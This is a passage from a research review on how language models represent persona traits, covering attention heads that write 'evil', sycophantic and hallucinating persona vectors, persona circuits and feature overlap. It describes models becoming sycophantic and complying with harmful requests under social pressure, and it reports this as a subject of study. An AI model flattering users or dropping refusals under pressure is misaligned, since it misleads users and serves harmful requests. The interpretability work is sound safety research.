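When behaviours under one trait label change separately, that rules out the simplest account, in which the strength of one value, such as a wish to please, determines how much of each behaviour a model shows. The behaviours could still share a value, because each also depends on other things.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its recognition of harm is stronger than its eagerness to please. Harm recognition is 5 for every request, and social pressure adds 3 to eagerness. With invented numbers:

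| Training | Eagerness | Plain harmful request | Same request under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1, refuses | 5 − 7 = −2, complies |
| Same data with the direction added | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4, refuses | 5 − 4 = 1, refuses |

Eagerness to please affects every decision here, but reducing it doesn't change the response to the plain request. It changes the response only under pressure, when the decision is close. This explanation fits the larger models' results fairly well. It can't explain why the smallest model refused fewer plain requests after becoming less sycophantic, though that drop in refusals may be a side effect of the training.

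Changes that occur together are no easier to interpret. The sentences added to the pressured requests invite the model to please the user, so these requests partly measure sycophancy again. A model that has learned to resist flattery should do better on them, whatever produces its ordinary refusals. Wang, Zou and Wu also say that the revised training recipes behind some of the recoveries are exploratory.

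Neither result shows whether sycophancy and refusal separate upstream or downstream. Fine-tuning changed weights throughout the language model, so it could have altered the two behaviours at either stage.

### Three heads that write six personas

Whole personas have a great deal in common, at least where the model writes their directions, even though behaviours as close as flattery and agreement can be separated. *Steering at the Source* traced six persona vectors in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a defeatist "loser".

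In each model, the direction of the persona vector changes sharply at one attention layer and stays fairly constant afterwards. To find the heads responsible, the researchers calculated each head's average output with the trait minus its average output without it. If $u_i$ is this difference for head $i$, the head's score is

$$s_i = u_i \cdot \sum_j u_j$$

A head scores highly if its contribution is large and points in the same direction as the layer's total change. For example, if two heads contribute (3, 0) and (1, 1), the total is (4, 1), so the first head scores 12 and the second scores 5.

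In layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Adding a persona vector at these heads increased the trait, although the most effective head varied between personas. When a system prompt asked Qwen for the trait, ablating high-scoring heads in three layers sharply reduced the trait, while ablating random heads did not. Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and its score on a general-knowledge test was stable.

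So a few attention heads largely produce these persona signals, at least in these two models. In the larger Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, similar heads are spread over several layers.

If the heads that write malice also write humour, finding that two kinds of malicious behaviour depend on the same heads is little evidence that they share a later computation. All six vectors come from contrasting system prompts, so the heads may simply carry whatever character the prompt describes into the answer. The three attention heads that *Steering at the Source* identified in Qwen may therefore do for personas in general what the hub heads in Gemma seem to do for sycophancy.

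### From description to expression

Two other studies describe writing followed by reading. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, by Poonia and Jain, reports in its abstract that early MLPs turn the words that assign a persona into richer representations, which attention heads in the middle layers then use to shape the model's answers on an objective task. The MLPs help to write the persona, and the heads read their output. The heads may also write something that later layers use, so whether a component is a reader or a writer depends on which signal we are following.

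The lay summary of *Tracing the Persona Circuit* describes three stages in role-play. The model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention and turns that intention into words. It writes the persona in the first two stages and reads it in the third. When the model drifts back to the default assistant in long conversations, the summary attributes much of the drift to a character signal that is present but too weak to overcome assistant-like behaviour. Strengthening the signal made the characters more consistent.

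The abstract and the lay summary support a general order of processing. Neither compares different behaviours of the same character, so they don't show whether those behaviours share the last step.

### Late features and the wording of a character

Feature-level comparisons make personas look much more separate. The abstract of Murugan, in *Persona Subgraphs*, reports attribution graphs for eight personas in Gemma 2 2B. On average, two personas shared 21.3% of their features by the Jaccard index. For two sets of equal size, that means about 35% of each persona's features also appear in the other's:

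$$\frac{2 \times 0.213}{1 + 0.213} \approx 0.35$$

Each persona also had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of a 26-layer model. Amplifying these features changed the model's output. Features so close to the output may concern a character's vocabulary and tone more than its decisions. For example, a pirate and a professor might decide what to recommend in the same way and differ mostly in how they word it.

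The abstract also doesn't compare two sets of prompts for the same persona, so some of the difference may come from repeating the search.

Related work on a different model, Gemma 3 4B, supports the idea that late differences often concern expression. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared four characters in that model, a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It selected sparse features at three depths and classified them by what steering with them did. The table counts features that all four characters shared, features for tone, and features for concepts such as teaching or machinery.

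| Layer (of 34) | Selected features | Shared by all four characters | Tone features | Concept features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 108 | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| 17 | 225 | 30 | 48 | 24 |
| 22 | 196 | 12 | 36 | 42 |

The characters share fewer features in deeper layers, as tone and concept features become more common. They probably share more features overall than the table suggests, because the researchers discarded features that were about equally common in every setting they tested. Layer 22 is only about two thirds of the way through the model, so the results don't cover the final layers, where Murugan found most signature features.

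Later layers also seem able to use many of these features whoever is speaking. When Danilov and colleagues steered the ordinary Assistant with them, about 94% of the tone features at layers 17 and 22 had a consistent effect, as did 92% of the concept features at layer 17 and 71% at layer 22. For example, a childlike tone feature typical of the dog can also change how the Assistant speaks. The percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers had kept only features with consistent effects in at least two of their six groups of steering tests.

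Two personas with different active features could therefore still share the machinery that turns those features into words. But a childlike tone is closely tied to word choice, while choosing whether to deceive someone requires more processing. The steering results don't show whether personas share that processing too.
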